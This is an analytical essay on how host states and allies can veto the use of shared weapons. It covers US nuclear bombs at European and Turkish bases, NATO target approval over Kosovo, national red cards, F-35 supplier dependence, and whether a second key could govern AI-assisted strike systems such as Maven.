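A lock or a guard delays unauthorized use of a weapon, and is good enough if the delay is longer than the owner needs to recover, disable or destroy it. This standard is an inference from the three cases, and it makes the ability to remove a weapon almost as important as the quality of its lock. In 1959, before the Jupiter missiles went to Turkey, the American official Henry Owen warned in a memorandum released by the National Security Archive that the United States could not easily recall them "if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power".

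Removing the weapons usually requires the host's help, and the owner is most likely to want them back when the host is least able or willing to give it. According to a White House memorandum with key words missing, Schlesinger told Ford in August 1975 that the United States could not get something out of Turkey, or obtain something there, without Turkish agreement. They were discussing the nuclear sites. In 2016 an air evacuation would have needed an open runway and open airspace, but the Turkish government had closed the airspace.

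The owner may also have political reasons to leave its weapons in the host country. According to the custody history, the United States removed some of its bombs from an unnamed country in 1975 and planned to finish the withdrawal in the 1977 budget year. The State Department asked for a delay until Congress had considered a defence cooperation agreement with that country, and the Pentagon put the withdrawal on hold in March 1977. The country was probably Turkey or Greece, since the United States was negotiating such agreements with both.

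Withdrawing weapons can insult an ally, much as asking for a second key can, so governments tend to postpone it while relations are delicate. In 1974, unloading the weapons was easier than withdrawing them. The weapons stayed in the host country, so both governments could still describe the arrangement as intact, but the host's forces would have found them much harder to use. The United States could also reverse the unloading once the crisis had passed.

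## 2022–2026: What host states can block today

American bombs are still at Incirlik, ten years after the coup attempt. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States keeps about 100 B61-12s at six bases in five European countries, and roughly as many at home for its fighter aircraft. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate for each base.

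| Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft, which would have to fly in |

The ranges add up to 40–60 bombs for allied aircraft and 40–60 for American ones, so hosts can keep only about half the bombs from being flown by grounding their own pilots. Turkish F-16s could carry some of the bombs at Incirlik in an emergency. Greece has a reserve squadron with a nuclear role but hosts no bombs.

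American personnel have custody of the bombs at every base, and the United States holds the codes. Its promises to the hosts are mostly secret. Kristensen and colleagues describe separate agreements on exchanging nuclear information, on storing and releasing the weapons, and on technical procedures between the two militaries. The technical agreements have code names, such as Stone Ax for Italy and Pine Cone for Belgium. Among the five hosts, available records show only that the United States promised joint decision to Italy and consultation to West Germany.

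### Whether Britain is a host

ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists Britain as a sixth host. Whether the count is five or six depends on what a C-17 transport aircraft carried in July 2025 from the depot in New Mexico to RAF Lakenheath, an American-run base in eastern England. The C-17 is the only type of aircraft that may move the US Air Force's nuclear weapons.

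Nukewatch UK's *How the US Air Force brought nuclear weapons to Lakenheath air base* describes a strict no-fly zone around the base while the aircraft was there, and includes photographs of the unloading. The group believes the cargo was B61-12 bombs. The analyst Alberque agrees in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, and thinks Washington meant the move to be visible. The Arms Control Association's *UK Seeks to Boost Nuclear Capability* says more cautiously that the flight activity strongly suggested a delivery.

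Johns (2025), in *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment*, accepts that the signs of a deployment are strong but doubts that the base was ready. Builders were fencing ten aircraft shelters, although the plans called for 22. The US Air Force had told Congress that Lakenheath could not take on the nuclear mission without a new command post, which it did not expect to finish until July 2031. Kristensen and colleagues leave the question open but expect Lakenheath to hold about 20 bombs eventually, which would bring the European total to about 120.

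Both sides may be partly right, since the Air Force could have delivered a few bombs before finishing everything it wanted for a permanent mission. Either way, Britain would have no crews of its own to ground at Lakenheath, because the aircraft there are American. It would have to rely on the old promise of joint decision or obstruct the base.

Britain also plans to buy 12 F-35As and base them at nearby RAF Marham, where they would carry American nuclear bombs from the mid-2030s. The British government could ground the aircraft, but it could not use the bombs without the American president's authorisation. Parliament's Defence Committee has asked how this requirement affects British sovereignty. Britain would have the same kind of veto over these bombs as Belgium, although it also has its own nuclear weapons on submarines.

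### Approval by the Nuclear Planning Group

According to NATO's 2022 factsheet, any nuclear mission requires the Nuclear Planning Group's approval. Majnemer finds this puzzling if the bombs serve only to make a credible threat, because the United States resisted such a commitment throughout the Cold War. But the United States also has reasons to reassure its allies, including that it wants to keep stationing weapons on their territory.

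The group now has 31 members. If each government had a 95% chance of replying in time, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that all 31 would do so would be only about 20% (0.95³¹), even if none objected. In November 2024 NATO committed an initial $500 million to modernising its systems for nuclear command, control and consultation. Better communications would make a timely reply more likely, but a government could still refuse.

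Some governments would probably refuse. Majnemer expects allies to disagree about whether to respond with nuclear or conventional weapons if Russia carried out a limited nuclear strike or was losing a war. Kristensen and colleagues find it hard to imagine unanimity unless an enemy had already attacked a member with nuclear weapons. The factsheet says the British prime minister's authorisation is required, but they find it unclear why American bombs should need it.

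If Washington went ahead anyway, allies without bombs could withhold only their supporting aircraft. As of 2023, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Poland and two unidentified allies had agreed to provide such support. Majnemer notes that some of them might help even without NATO's approval, depending on the target.

More countries now practise this role. In October 2025, 14 countries took part in NATO's annual nuclear exercise with 71 aircraft, and Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden sent fighters together for the first time. Each additional participant makes the others easier to replace, which can weaken the veto each country gets from taking part.

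### Ghedi, Aviano and Incirlik

Host states can withhold more, but how much depends on whose aircraft are at the base. Italy can order its Tornado crews at Ghedi to stand down, and Belgium can do the same with its own crews at Kleine Brogel. The United States can get around a refusal in the same ways at both bases.

Two American squadrons are permanently based at Aviano alongside the bombs. To stop the squadrons, Italy would have to obstruct the base or close its airspace to aircraft already in the country, which would be a much riskier way to refuse.

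Turkey does not let the United States base fighter-bombers permanently at Incirlik. In a crisis, American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs, or transport aircraft would have to take them out. Turkey could hinder both by closing its airspace. Turkey may therefore have a stronger practical veto than Italy has at Aviano, even though Turkish pilots have only a contingency role, because continuing to refuse entry to foreign aircraft is easier than confronting armed ones already on the runway. Majnemer describes the different arrangements at the two bases but does not rank the vetoes, so this comparison is an inference.

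The United States can also now remove its bombs from the bases more easily. Kleine Brogel, Büchel, Ghedi and Volkel all have new loading pads for C-17s. Kristensen and colleagues think the pad at Volkel is probably meant to help move weapons on and off the base quickly. A host that had grounded its pilots might have little time to decide whether to stop the bombs from leaving.

A successful veto might keep a host's own territory and forces out of a nuclear attack, but it could not prevent the attack, since the United States has other nuclear weapons that don't need a European runway. A host could refuse to help deliver the B61-12, which has a yield of up to 50 kilotons, but American submarines carry a few missile warheads of about 8 kilotons that could also serve for a limited strike. Congress also wants a new nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032.

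### Whether a host would refuse

Majnemer gives several reasons to expect host states to be reluctant. The current hosts are far from NATO's eastern border, and Germany does not face the danger of a rapid Russian advance that West Germany faced in the Cold War. Host governments may therefore worry more about being drawn into a nuclear war than about losing territory. Turkey has friendlier relations with Russia than the others and has sometimes blocked consensus in NATO. In several host countries, parties sceptical of NATO have gained influence.

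Public opinion supports the same conclusion. According to Majnemer, a 2023 study by Michal Onderco, Michal Smetana and Tom Etienne found that attitudes to nuclear weapons in Germany and the Netherlands had become more favourable since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Most respondents in both countries still opposed using them, even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. But respondents surveyed in peacetime may feel differently after an actual strike, and a government would decide without a referendum.

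Past opposition in Belgium and Germany did not remove the bombs. In January 2020 the Belgian parliament narrowly rejected a resolution to withdraw them. Two of the three parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 had campaigned for withdrawal, but their coalition agreement kept the bombs. Majnemer argues that politicians could avoid the subject because most voters paid little attention to it. A greater danger of nuclear war might make voters care more about who can authorise a launch from their country.

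A stronger American guarantee might not reassure them. Lauren Sukin's 2020 study of South Korea, which Majnemer cites, found that people who had more faith in the guarantee could be more likely to want a South Korean bomb. Sukin argues that people who believe the United States would use nuclear weapons also worry that it might do so against their wishes, and that a national arsenal would give them back some control. South Korea had no American bombs on its soil, so this fear is not limited to host states. In a Chicago Council poll released in February 2022, 71% of South Koreans favoured a national nuclear arsenal and 56% favoured hosting American weapons.

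Sukin's finding complicates the credibility–consensus trade-off, because a more believable threat may also increase allies' demand for a veto. The finding may not apply equally in Europe, where some governments can already ground their own pilots, but it is a reason not to assume that frightened allies will leave the decision to Washington.

A veto protects a host from attack only if others believe the host can enforce it. An enemy considering a strike on a base has little reason to care that the host opposes nuclear use if the host can't prevent it.

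The hosts have only weak physical means of refusal, so they also have to trust the United States. In Majnemer's account, they must believe that it will respect their basic security interests, keep its promises to consult them and look after the weapons competently. President Trump has given them reasons for doubt by threatening the sovereignty of Canada and Greenland and by making the defence of allies conditional on their spending. His administration also fired staff from the agency that oversees the nuclear stockpile and then rehired them.

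### Hosting as a way to hold the alliance together

In *Still a useful myth?*, Desmaele (2025) concludes from archives, parliamentary records and interviews with officials that the bombs are in Europe mainly as a tool for managing the alliance. Desmaele thinks the debate about their military usefulness misses this. Many allied governments seriously doubt the mission's military value but have resisted both expanding and ending it.

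Hosting nuclear weapons diverts attention from awkward questions about who pays for conventional defence. It also makes the hosts share political responsibility for nuclear deterrence, which helps keep NATO committed to it. And because the weapons are American, their presence obliges the United States and its allies to keep talking to each other.

Desmaele's argument, if right, helps explain why host governments have accepted such incomplete vetoes. They benefit from the arrangement every day but would need a veto only in a war. Majnemer agrees that NATO kept the bombs mostly for political reasons in the 2010s, but expects allies to care more about authorisation once they start to see the bombs as weapons that someone might use.

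Desmaele stresses the arrangement's past durability, but British plans and the 2026 talks suggest that it is becoming less durable. But these changes may also help manage the alliance. The Associated Press describes a larger nuclear presence as a way to reassure allies while Trump reduces the American conventional role in Europe.

### Poland and the Baltic states

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was open to placing parts of its nuclear arsenal in more European countries. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were reportedly interested in hosting bases for American dual-capable aircraft. The newspaper's source said an agreement was not imminent (Höller 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*).

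In August BlackSeaNews' *NATO Considers Placing Nuclear Weapons in Finland, Lithuania and Poland* (2026) relayed a German newspaper report that named the three countries as possible hosts. Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were taking part in talks, although Poland denied any plan to host bombs. In 2022 Finland's president had ruled out stationing nuclear weapons in the country. NATO told Russia in 1997 that it had no intention of building nuclear storage sites in the countries that joined later, though several analysts think that statement stopped applying when Russia annexed Crimea.

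If Poland received both the bombs and the mission to deliver them, it would have the same practical veto as Belgium. A Baltic state that hosted only American aircraft would be in Italy's position at Aviano. Majnemer expects Poland and the Baltic states to care more about a credible threat than consensus, so they might be less inclined than the present hosts to use a veto.

In comments to the Associated Press, Polish analyst Artur Kacprzyk suggested a compromise he called "nuclear sharing light". Polish aircraft would be certified to carry American bombs, but the bombs would stay in other countries. Polish crews could take over if an enemy destroyed German or Dutch aircraft before they could deliver their weapons.

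This would give Poland a veto over its own aircraft, but it could weaken Germany's, because the United States could in principle release the bombs at Büchel to Polish pilots if German pilots refused a mission. Germany could then stop the mission only by closing the base or its airspace, which is a harder decision than grounding its own crews. Kacprzyk proposed the Polish aircraft to replace losses, not to get around a refusal, but they could do either.

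By November the Pentagon had named Poland a pillar of "NATO 3.0", its plan for allies to take more responsibility for Europe's defence. Olech (2026), in *NATO 3.0 is taking shape*, expects the Baltic states to join regular consultations under the plan in 2027. They already have a voice on nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, and another forum would give them nothing physical to withhold.

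### The French offer

In March 2025 President Macron said he would open a debate on protecting France's European allies with French nuclear weapons. Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, had just asked to discuss nuclear sharing with France and Britain. In 2026 Poland said it would join a French initiative to coordinate nuclear deterrence with European allies. Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden, Denmark and Norway also expressed interest.

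France owns the warheads and the aircraft and supplies the crews. It does not belong to the Nuclear Planning Group, and its nuclear forces are outside NATO's integrated command. A partner would therefore be unable to block a French strike by grounding its own pilots or withholding approval in NATO. West Germany was in a similar position in the 1970s, when it worried about French missiles aimed at targets on its territory.

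A partner could gain some practical control if French nuclear aircraft operated from its bases. In April 2025 French Rafale fighters, some of them from a nuclear base, went to Sweden for an exercise. Sweden could have refused to let such aircraft take off on a nuclear mission, but France could have avoided a refusal by flying them home first. France plans to station two more nuclear squadrons at Luxeuil, in eastern France, by 2035, which would double its number of nuclear-capable Rafales without needing a foreign base.

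Kristensen and colleagues see no sign that France wants to take over the American role in nuclear sharing. A French guarantee might still appeal to allies who doubt that Washington would defend them, but it would give them less power to block nuclear use than Belgium has now.

### Russia's deployment in Belarus

When President Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, he said he was only doing what the United States had done for decades. Russia has supplied Belarus with Iskander missile launchers, and Belarusian Su-25 aircraft are supposed to carry Russian bombs. Russia is believed to control the warheads.

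It is not certain that any Russian warheads are in Belarus. Putin said in June 2023 that the first ones had arrived. In December 2025 Kristensen and colleagues still could not confirm this, though they found strong evidence that Russia was close to finishing a storage site near Asipovichy, in the centre of the country. Russia might be planning to bring warheads in only during a crisis.

President Lukashenko of Belarus has claimed the power both to use the Russian nuclear weapons hosted by his country and to block their use. In June 2023 he said, "These are our weapons and we will use them", and the next month he said he had a veto. Kristensen and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Russia would let Belarus launch the weapons independently. They are less sure how much influence Belarus has over Russian decisions.

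Belarus might have a limited veto, because its crews could refuse to fire, as Belgian pilots could refuse to fly. But it is unclear how much Russia depends on these crews, because the Su-25 pilots reportedly trained for only about two weeks, whereas NATO's nuclear certification can take months or years. Russia could also launch similar missiles from its own territory.

If the warheads are still in Russia, Lukashenko could refuse to admit them, much as Turkey could refuse entry to American aircraft. But this would work only if his government were as able to refuse Moscow as Turkey's is to refuse Washington.

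## 1999–2026: Allied vetoes over conventional and software-dependent weapons

No host state has ever had to ground its pilots to stop a nuclear strike, so nobody knows whether one would. But allies have blocked conventional air strikes, most visibly in the spring of 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to end its forces' violence against the Albanian population of Kosovo. Governments had to review target after target while the war went on. Joint control of an automated force would be closer to this than to a nuclear veto, which applies to one enormous decision.

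### Target approval over Kosovo

Under American doctrine, political leaders give broad guidance and the military commander picks the individual targets. According to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, NATO departed from this doctrine in Kosovo because its governments feared that civilian deaths would turn the public against the war and split the alliance. They approved only about 50 targets before the bombing began and expected it to last two days.

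Lieutenant General Michael Short, NATO's air commander, had assumed that he would choose the targets. He recalls in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin instead approved individual fixed targets, such as bridges. He could attack tanks and other mobile targets on his own authority. Nardulli, Perry and colleagues add in *Disjointed War* (2002) that ambassadors on NATO's council and authorities in the countries hosting the aircraft also helped approve targets.

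The reviews often added two weeks to the approval of a target. Of the 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved, 495, or about 64%, also needed approval from someone higher. More than 150 targets were still awaiting approval when the war ended. The 495 targets averaged about six a day over the campaign, far below the pace of the AI-assisted American strikes on Iran in 2026.

Allied vetoes caused only part of the delay, because the American president and defense secretary also reviewed targets. GAO counted the targets that needed higher approval but not the refusals, so its figures don't measure how often allies vetoed a target.

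Partial approval could spoil a plan. Officers who wanted to stop production at an oil refinery submitted several targets there, but were allowed to strike only some of them, and the refinery never shut down completely. Sometimes a government withdrew its approval so late that aircraft turned back on the way to the target.

More aircraft would not have solved this. In April, Short and his superior, Admiral James Ellis, advised against sending hundreds more American aircraft, partly because they did not have enough approved targets. An automated force would probably reach the same limit sooner, because faster weapons do not help people approve their use any faster.

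Some senior American officials, who had disliked the restrictions, guessed that the campaign lasted two or three times as long as it would have under normal doctrine. Other officials doubted that the war would have begun if some allies had expected it to last almost three months. GAO found that NATO had limited the campaign to secure the allies' support. The Americans may therefore have had to choose between a slow campaign with allies and no NATO campaign at all.

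### Standing limits and their costs

Later in the war, the governments gave the commanding general standing authorisation to approve a fixed target himself if an attack would potentially cause fewer than 20 civilian casualties. This spared the governments many small decisions, but it also gave a good deal of power to whoever estimated the casualties.

Other standing limits restricted Short further. On about the fiftieth day, two F-16s destroyed a bridge outside Niš on a Saturday afternoon. It was market day, and about 20 civilians were on or near the bridge. Short was then ordered to bomb bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning, and never at weekends, on market days or on holidays. He complained that the Yugoslavs would work out the pattern in about 48 hours and know when to defend their bridges. A fixed rule that the enemy can infer from a few days' bombing has this weakness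 whether people or software follow it.

Short would have preferred the leaders to approve whole categories of target, such as power grids or arms production, and give him a list of exceptions. A government's silence would then have counted as consent, whereas under target-by-target approval it held up the strike.

### How commanders worked around a refusal

Every day Short's staff sent the allies the air tasking order, a list of the next day's targets that covered a thousand or more aircraft. Each nation asked its capital whether it could accept the targets it had been assigned. Many capitals refused some because they did not consider them valid military targets. If the refusal came early enough, Short gave the target to a nation with a less restrictive view of the law. If the aircraft were already in the air, he cancelled the strike.

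Britain reviewed the targets of American B-52 and B-1 bombers at Fairford and F-15E fighters at Lakenheath, as well as those of its own aircraft. Short remembered Parliament approving the targets, but in a February 2000 speech attributed the decisions to the British government (Short 2000), which is more plausible. The arrangement resembles the 1951 promise of joint decision over American bases, which Macmillan had said was not limited to nuclear weapons. But the United States could in principle have sent aircraft based elsewhere, such as the B-2 bombers flying from Missouri, to a target that Britain had refused.

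France went further and refused to let any ally bomb some targets, including a bridge Short calls the "Rock-and-roll Bridge". He was annoyed that a nation providing less than 10% of the effort could overrule the United States, which provided about 70% of the aircraft. France had no physical means of stopping an American bomber. Its veto worked because the United States wanted to keep NATO together, which in Short's view was the only American national interest in the war. A promise to get allies' agreement before acting can therefore be effective without a physical lock if the stronger partner values the alliance more than the target.

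The Americans kept some of their operations from the allies. They wrote an American-only tasking order for their stealth aircraft. On the first night, an allied crew member on a NATO radar aircraft demanded to know what some unexplained aircraft were doing over Hungary. They were American F-117 stealth fighters and their escorts. When an allied officer asked why nobody was attacking certain missile sites, Short could only answer, "Air Commodore, trust me". The Americans had also put an all-American task force in the middle of NATO's command structure to run the war. Allied air chiefs later told Short privately that they would never let that happen again.

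Short mentions concern for secret technology, and perhaps for timing, as reasons for the separate tasking order. Nothing suggests that the Americans used the order to bomb targets the allies had refused, but it would have let them do so, because an ally cannot veto a mission it does not know about.

### Red cards and national caveats

In later air wars, refusing targets became a regular staff job. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019) describes how an American headquarters assigns targets to jets from different countries, and how each country's "red card" team must approve a target before its own jet strikes. An officer called the red card holder leads the team. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a project at Utrecht University, legal and intelligence experts help this officer keep to the national mandate, which sets out what the country's forces may do.

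National caveats are the restrictions a government writes into such a mandate. They apply to a whole operation, so a commander can plan around them. The red card holder applies them to a particular strike and can catch cases nobody foresaw. A late red card is more disruptive than a caveat because other aircraft may be relying on the one that drops out. Short wanted to hear about national limits before his pilots were refuelling in the air, because a refusal at that point could break up the whole formation.

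A country that uses a red card withdraws its own forces from a strike, but the others can still attack the target. Suppose five air forces could each carry out a strike, and each would refuse one target in five, independently of the rest. If all five had to approve, only about 33% of targets would pass (0.8⁵). If one willing air force were enough, more than 99.9% would pass (1 − 0.2⁵). Real refusals are not independent, because the countries share intelligence and have similar laws, but the gap would still be large. A red card is therefore enough for a government that wants to keep its own pilots out of a strike, but a government that wants to prevent the strike needs something like the French veto of 1999.

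No public count of red cards seems to exist for any country, but records of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, show that Dutch F-16s flew about 3,000 missions against Islamic State between 2014 and 2018 and used weapons more than 2,100 times. Belgium also had a red card holder in that war. According to the Global Coalition's *Belgian F-16 fighter aircraft active in attacks against Daesh*, the holder analysed the legal aspects of every mission beforehand.

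In November 2019 the Dutch government told parliament that the senior Dutch officer at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar held the country's red card, the power to refuse a strike. The defence minister, Ollongren (2023), later explained in a letter that in the first period the commander of the Dutch detachment had held it, with help from an officer in Qatar. The officer who could refuse a strike therefore also commanded the unit that would fly it. He answered to The Hague, so the veto was still Dutch, but it was a weaker check than a separate officer would have been.

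### A veto based on a partner's intelligence

On 22 March 2016 Dutch F-16s bombed a building on the university campus in Mosul, Iraq, while another coalition member attacked the building next door. The coalition had identified both as an Islamic State headquarters. The Dutch defence staff's inquiry, *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026), concluded that people had probably been living in the building the Dutch hit and that the attack probably killed seven civilians: two men, four women and a child.

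The inquiry found no fault with the procedures. The Dutch had relied on their partners' intelligence, which gave them no reason to suspect that civilians were there. The coalition had also treated the two buildings as a single target, although a wall separated them. A conscientious red-card holder could have approved the strike on that evidence.

The Dutch also learned of the possible deaths very late. In 2017 the monitoring group Airwars reported possible civilian casualties to the American headquarters, which judged the report not credible and did not pass it on to the Dutch defence ministry. The ministry opened its inquiry only after Dutch journalists published their findings in March 2023. It then asked the Americans for information. They answered officially in September 2025 but had not answered the ministry's follow-up questions when it finished its inquiry report.

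Since July 2020 the Dutch have told their red card holders more explicitly to ask about the risk to civilians, according to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer. Asking may help when a partner has information it has not volunteered, but not when the partner's information is wrong. A government that wants to use its veto to catch a partner's errors needs its own way to look at the target.

### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

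About 45 or 50 days into the Kosovo war, several allies told Short that they had almost run out of precision-guided bombs. The US Air Force gave them some from its own shrinking stock. If it had refused, those allies would soon have had to stop precision bombing, even if no one had vetoed a target. There is no sign that Washington considered refusing, but the episode shows a second way to block an ally: withholding the munitions and other supplies its forces use up.

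The F-35 has made many allies dependent on American supplies in this way. Twenty countries have joined the programme, and several states that host American nuclear bombs have chosen the aircraft. In early 2025, amid tension between Washington and its allies, many people came to believe that the United States could disable foreign F-35s remotely. According to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*, the idea seems to have begun as an unsubstantiated rumour on social media. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two allies had publicly said they were reconsidering their plans for fighter aircraft.

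On 10 March the Swiss defence department said that remotely controlling or blocking the F-35 "is not possible" and that Switzerland could use it autonomously, according to Fliegerfaust's *Who controls a fighter that wins by sharing information*. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme stated, "There is no kill switch." Both had an interest in reassuring people, since the Pentagon is the seller's partner and the Swiss had to defend their choice to buy. Nobody has produced evidence of a switch, but buyers would find it hard to rule one out themselves because Lockheed Martin has repeatedly refused to give them the full source code, which runs to at least 8 million lines according to EurAsian Times' *NO "Kill Switch" In F-35!*.

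The denials also do not address a slower kind of control. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) said the F-35 needs constant American-controlled upgrades to operate in combat, and that delaying them could make a jet or even a whole fleet inoperable. Each flight also requires loading mission data, including what the sensors need to recognise threats. The War Zone's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* points out that Lockheed Martin, and to a lesser extent the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, have kept important data rights, and that the supply of parts depends heavily on the United States.

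Lockheed Martin replied that it delivers all the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain the aircraft. That may be true today, but critics worry about what would happen if Washington told the company to stop. How long an ally could keep flying would depend on its stock of parts and how quickly its mission data went out of date. It could probably fight a short war with what it had, though no public test has established how long the F-35 could operate without that support.

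Supplier control therefore differs from a red card in ways that matter for any shared force. A red card stops one strike, and the commander knows at once who refused and can ask another country. A supplier that withholds updates and parts weakens an entire fleet over weeks or months, and can blame a backlog. Any country that contributes aircraft to a coalition, however small, can hold a red card, but the United States has almost all the supplier control over the F-35. Foreign companies make some of the parts, but an ally that withheld them would also harm its own fleet and everyone else's.

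The United States, as the supplier, could eventually ground Dutch F-35s, but it could not force the Dutch to fly them. A host state that replaces its F-16s with F-35s can therefore still refuse to fly a nuclear mission, but it becomes less able to fight a conventional war that the United States disapproves of.

### Ukraine's long-range missiles

Suppliers can act much faster. On 23 August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that since late spring the Pentagon had been preventing Ukraine from firing ATACMS, an American long-range missile, at targets inside Russia. Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles* attributes the design of the unannounced approval process to Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had the final say. Online.UA's *The Pentagon has been blocking Ukraine's long-range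 strikes on Russia for months* reports that the Americans had refused at least one Ukrainian request.

All the published accounts rely on one newspaper's report, which cites unnamed officials. The Jerusalem Post noted that Ukraine's presidential office and defence ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report. President Trump had been ambiguous in public. On 21 August he said Ukraine had "no chance of winning" if it could not attack Russia, but he had earlier disagreed "very vehemently" with his predecessor's decision to allow long-range strikes with American weapons.

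Like a red card, this veto applied to individual strikes, but the United States held it over another country's forces. Ukraine had the missiles and its own soldiers to fire them, and it may have been physically able to launch without permission. If so, the veto depended on Washington's ability to withhold future deliveries and intelligence.

Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025) describes the review as covering any weapon that relied on American intelligence for a strike inside Russia. Online.UA names the Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile that received targeting data from the United States. Washington could therefore stop a strike by withholding the data, even if Britain or France had given Ukraine the missile and approved its use.

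A supplier's veto takes effect when a force runs out of what it already has, so withholding data can stop a force much sooner than withholding spare parts. A fighter may fly for some time on the parts already in its hangar, but a missile that needs new American data for every target depends on American consent each time.

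## 2024–2026: What a second key over an automated force could lock

The United States could withhold targeting data from Ukraine because Ukraine had no equivalent source. The software that runs an automated force is harder to withhold, since a copy works as well as the original. A second key over such a force would have to control something else the force needs.

In 2024 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding discussed "permissive action links for AI" in a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the lesson that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

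Ding's cases were about rivals making their own weapons safer. An AI version of a permissive action link would likewise tighten each government's control of its own systems without giving it a say over anyone else's. A shared lock would probably make the trust problem worse, because each partner would have to inspect the lock closely enough to trust it and would learn a good deal about the force in the process.

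Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. The precedents in these works include the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the regulation of nuclear power plants. Hatz does not mention nuclear sharing among them, but the search excluded some writing on AI-enabled weapons and could have missed a relevant work. Hatz argues that comparing nuclear technology with AI is useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

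### How an automated force differs from a bomb

The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps American forces combine intelligence and choose targets, has more than 100,000 military users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Nobody could guard software with so many users the way American troops guard the bombs at Kleine Brogel.

Any scheme that relies on custody of the software therefore fails once someone copies the software. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, note that the spread of trained model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model, has no direct nuclear parallel. But the force also needs aircraft, munitions, fuel and computers, which nobody can duplicate so easily, so the lock can move to one of those. Chip-based approval rules would put it on the computers.

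Some military software is becoming more centralised. The Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A force that cannot plan without one platform is easier to lock at one point, but also easier for an enemy to disable. A partner that had kept its older systems running could get around the lock by going back to them.

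Consent to drop a bomb ends when the bomb explodes, but an automated force can fight for months on a single consent, so that consent has to expire. This difference changes only the design of the key. It also gives the automated force one advantage, because a government that consented by mistake can withdraw its consent and limit the damage.

Most acts of an automated force are small, so a partner might not notice when a series of patrols and drone strikes had become a war. A key therefore needs an agreed threshold, such as a border or a number of strikes, and governments would argue over where to set it.

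The software also changes, so a partner might approve one version in spring and find another in use by autumn. Older autonomous weapons were easier to check. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the American Aegis and Patriot air defence systems as running on fixed if-then rules, whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify completely. Two governments could review such rules line by line, which they could not do with a large neural network.

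The holder of a second key could not easily test what an automated force's software would do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with nuclear verification. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can yet show as conclusively how an AI system is likely to behave. This greatly weakens a key whose holder must judge the software, but it matters much less if the holder must check something visible, such as whether launchers have left their base.

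### A key on every strike

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages about one target every 86 seconds (86,400 ÷ 1,000).

If an ally had held a key on each strike, one officer spending five minutes on each target could have reviewed 288 a day and would have needed about three and a half days for the first day's list. This would have slowed the strikes so much that any mobile missile launcher near the end of the list would probably have moved before the officer reached it.

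The ally could use more officers. Four on duty around the clock could keep up if each target took five minutes. If each target needed an hour from a team with a lawyer and an intelligence analyst, the ally would need about 42 teams working at any moment, or 125 spread over three shifts. A large military could staff that, but fairly junior people, not a minister, would then be turning the key, working from a file that the partner's software had put together. They could catch an obvious mistake but would have little basis for questioning anything else in the file, so most approvals would become a formality.

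A good objection to this arithmetic is that many of the first day's targets were presumably fixed sites that planners had chosen well before the war, so an ally could have spent weeks reviewing them. The girls' school in Minab was one such site. An American strike there on the first day killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. An ally with its own recent pictures might have objected to the target, but one that saw only the American file might well have approved it, as the Dutch did with the building in Mosul.

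Advance review would have helped less as the war went on. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that AI had cut some steps from hours or days to seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. A second reviewer who wrongly approved only one target in a thousand would still have allowed 13 bad strikes.

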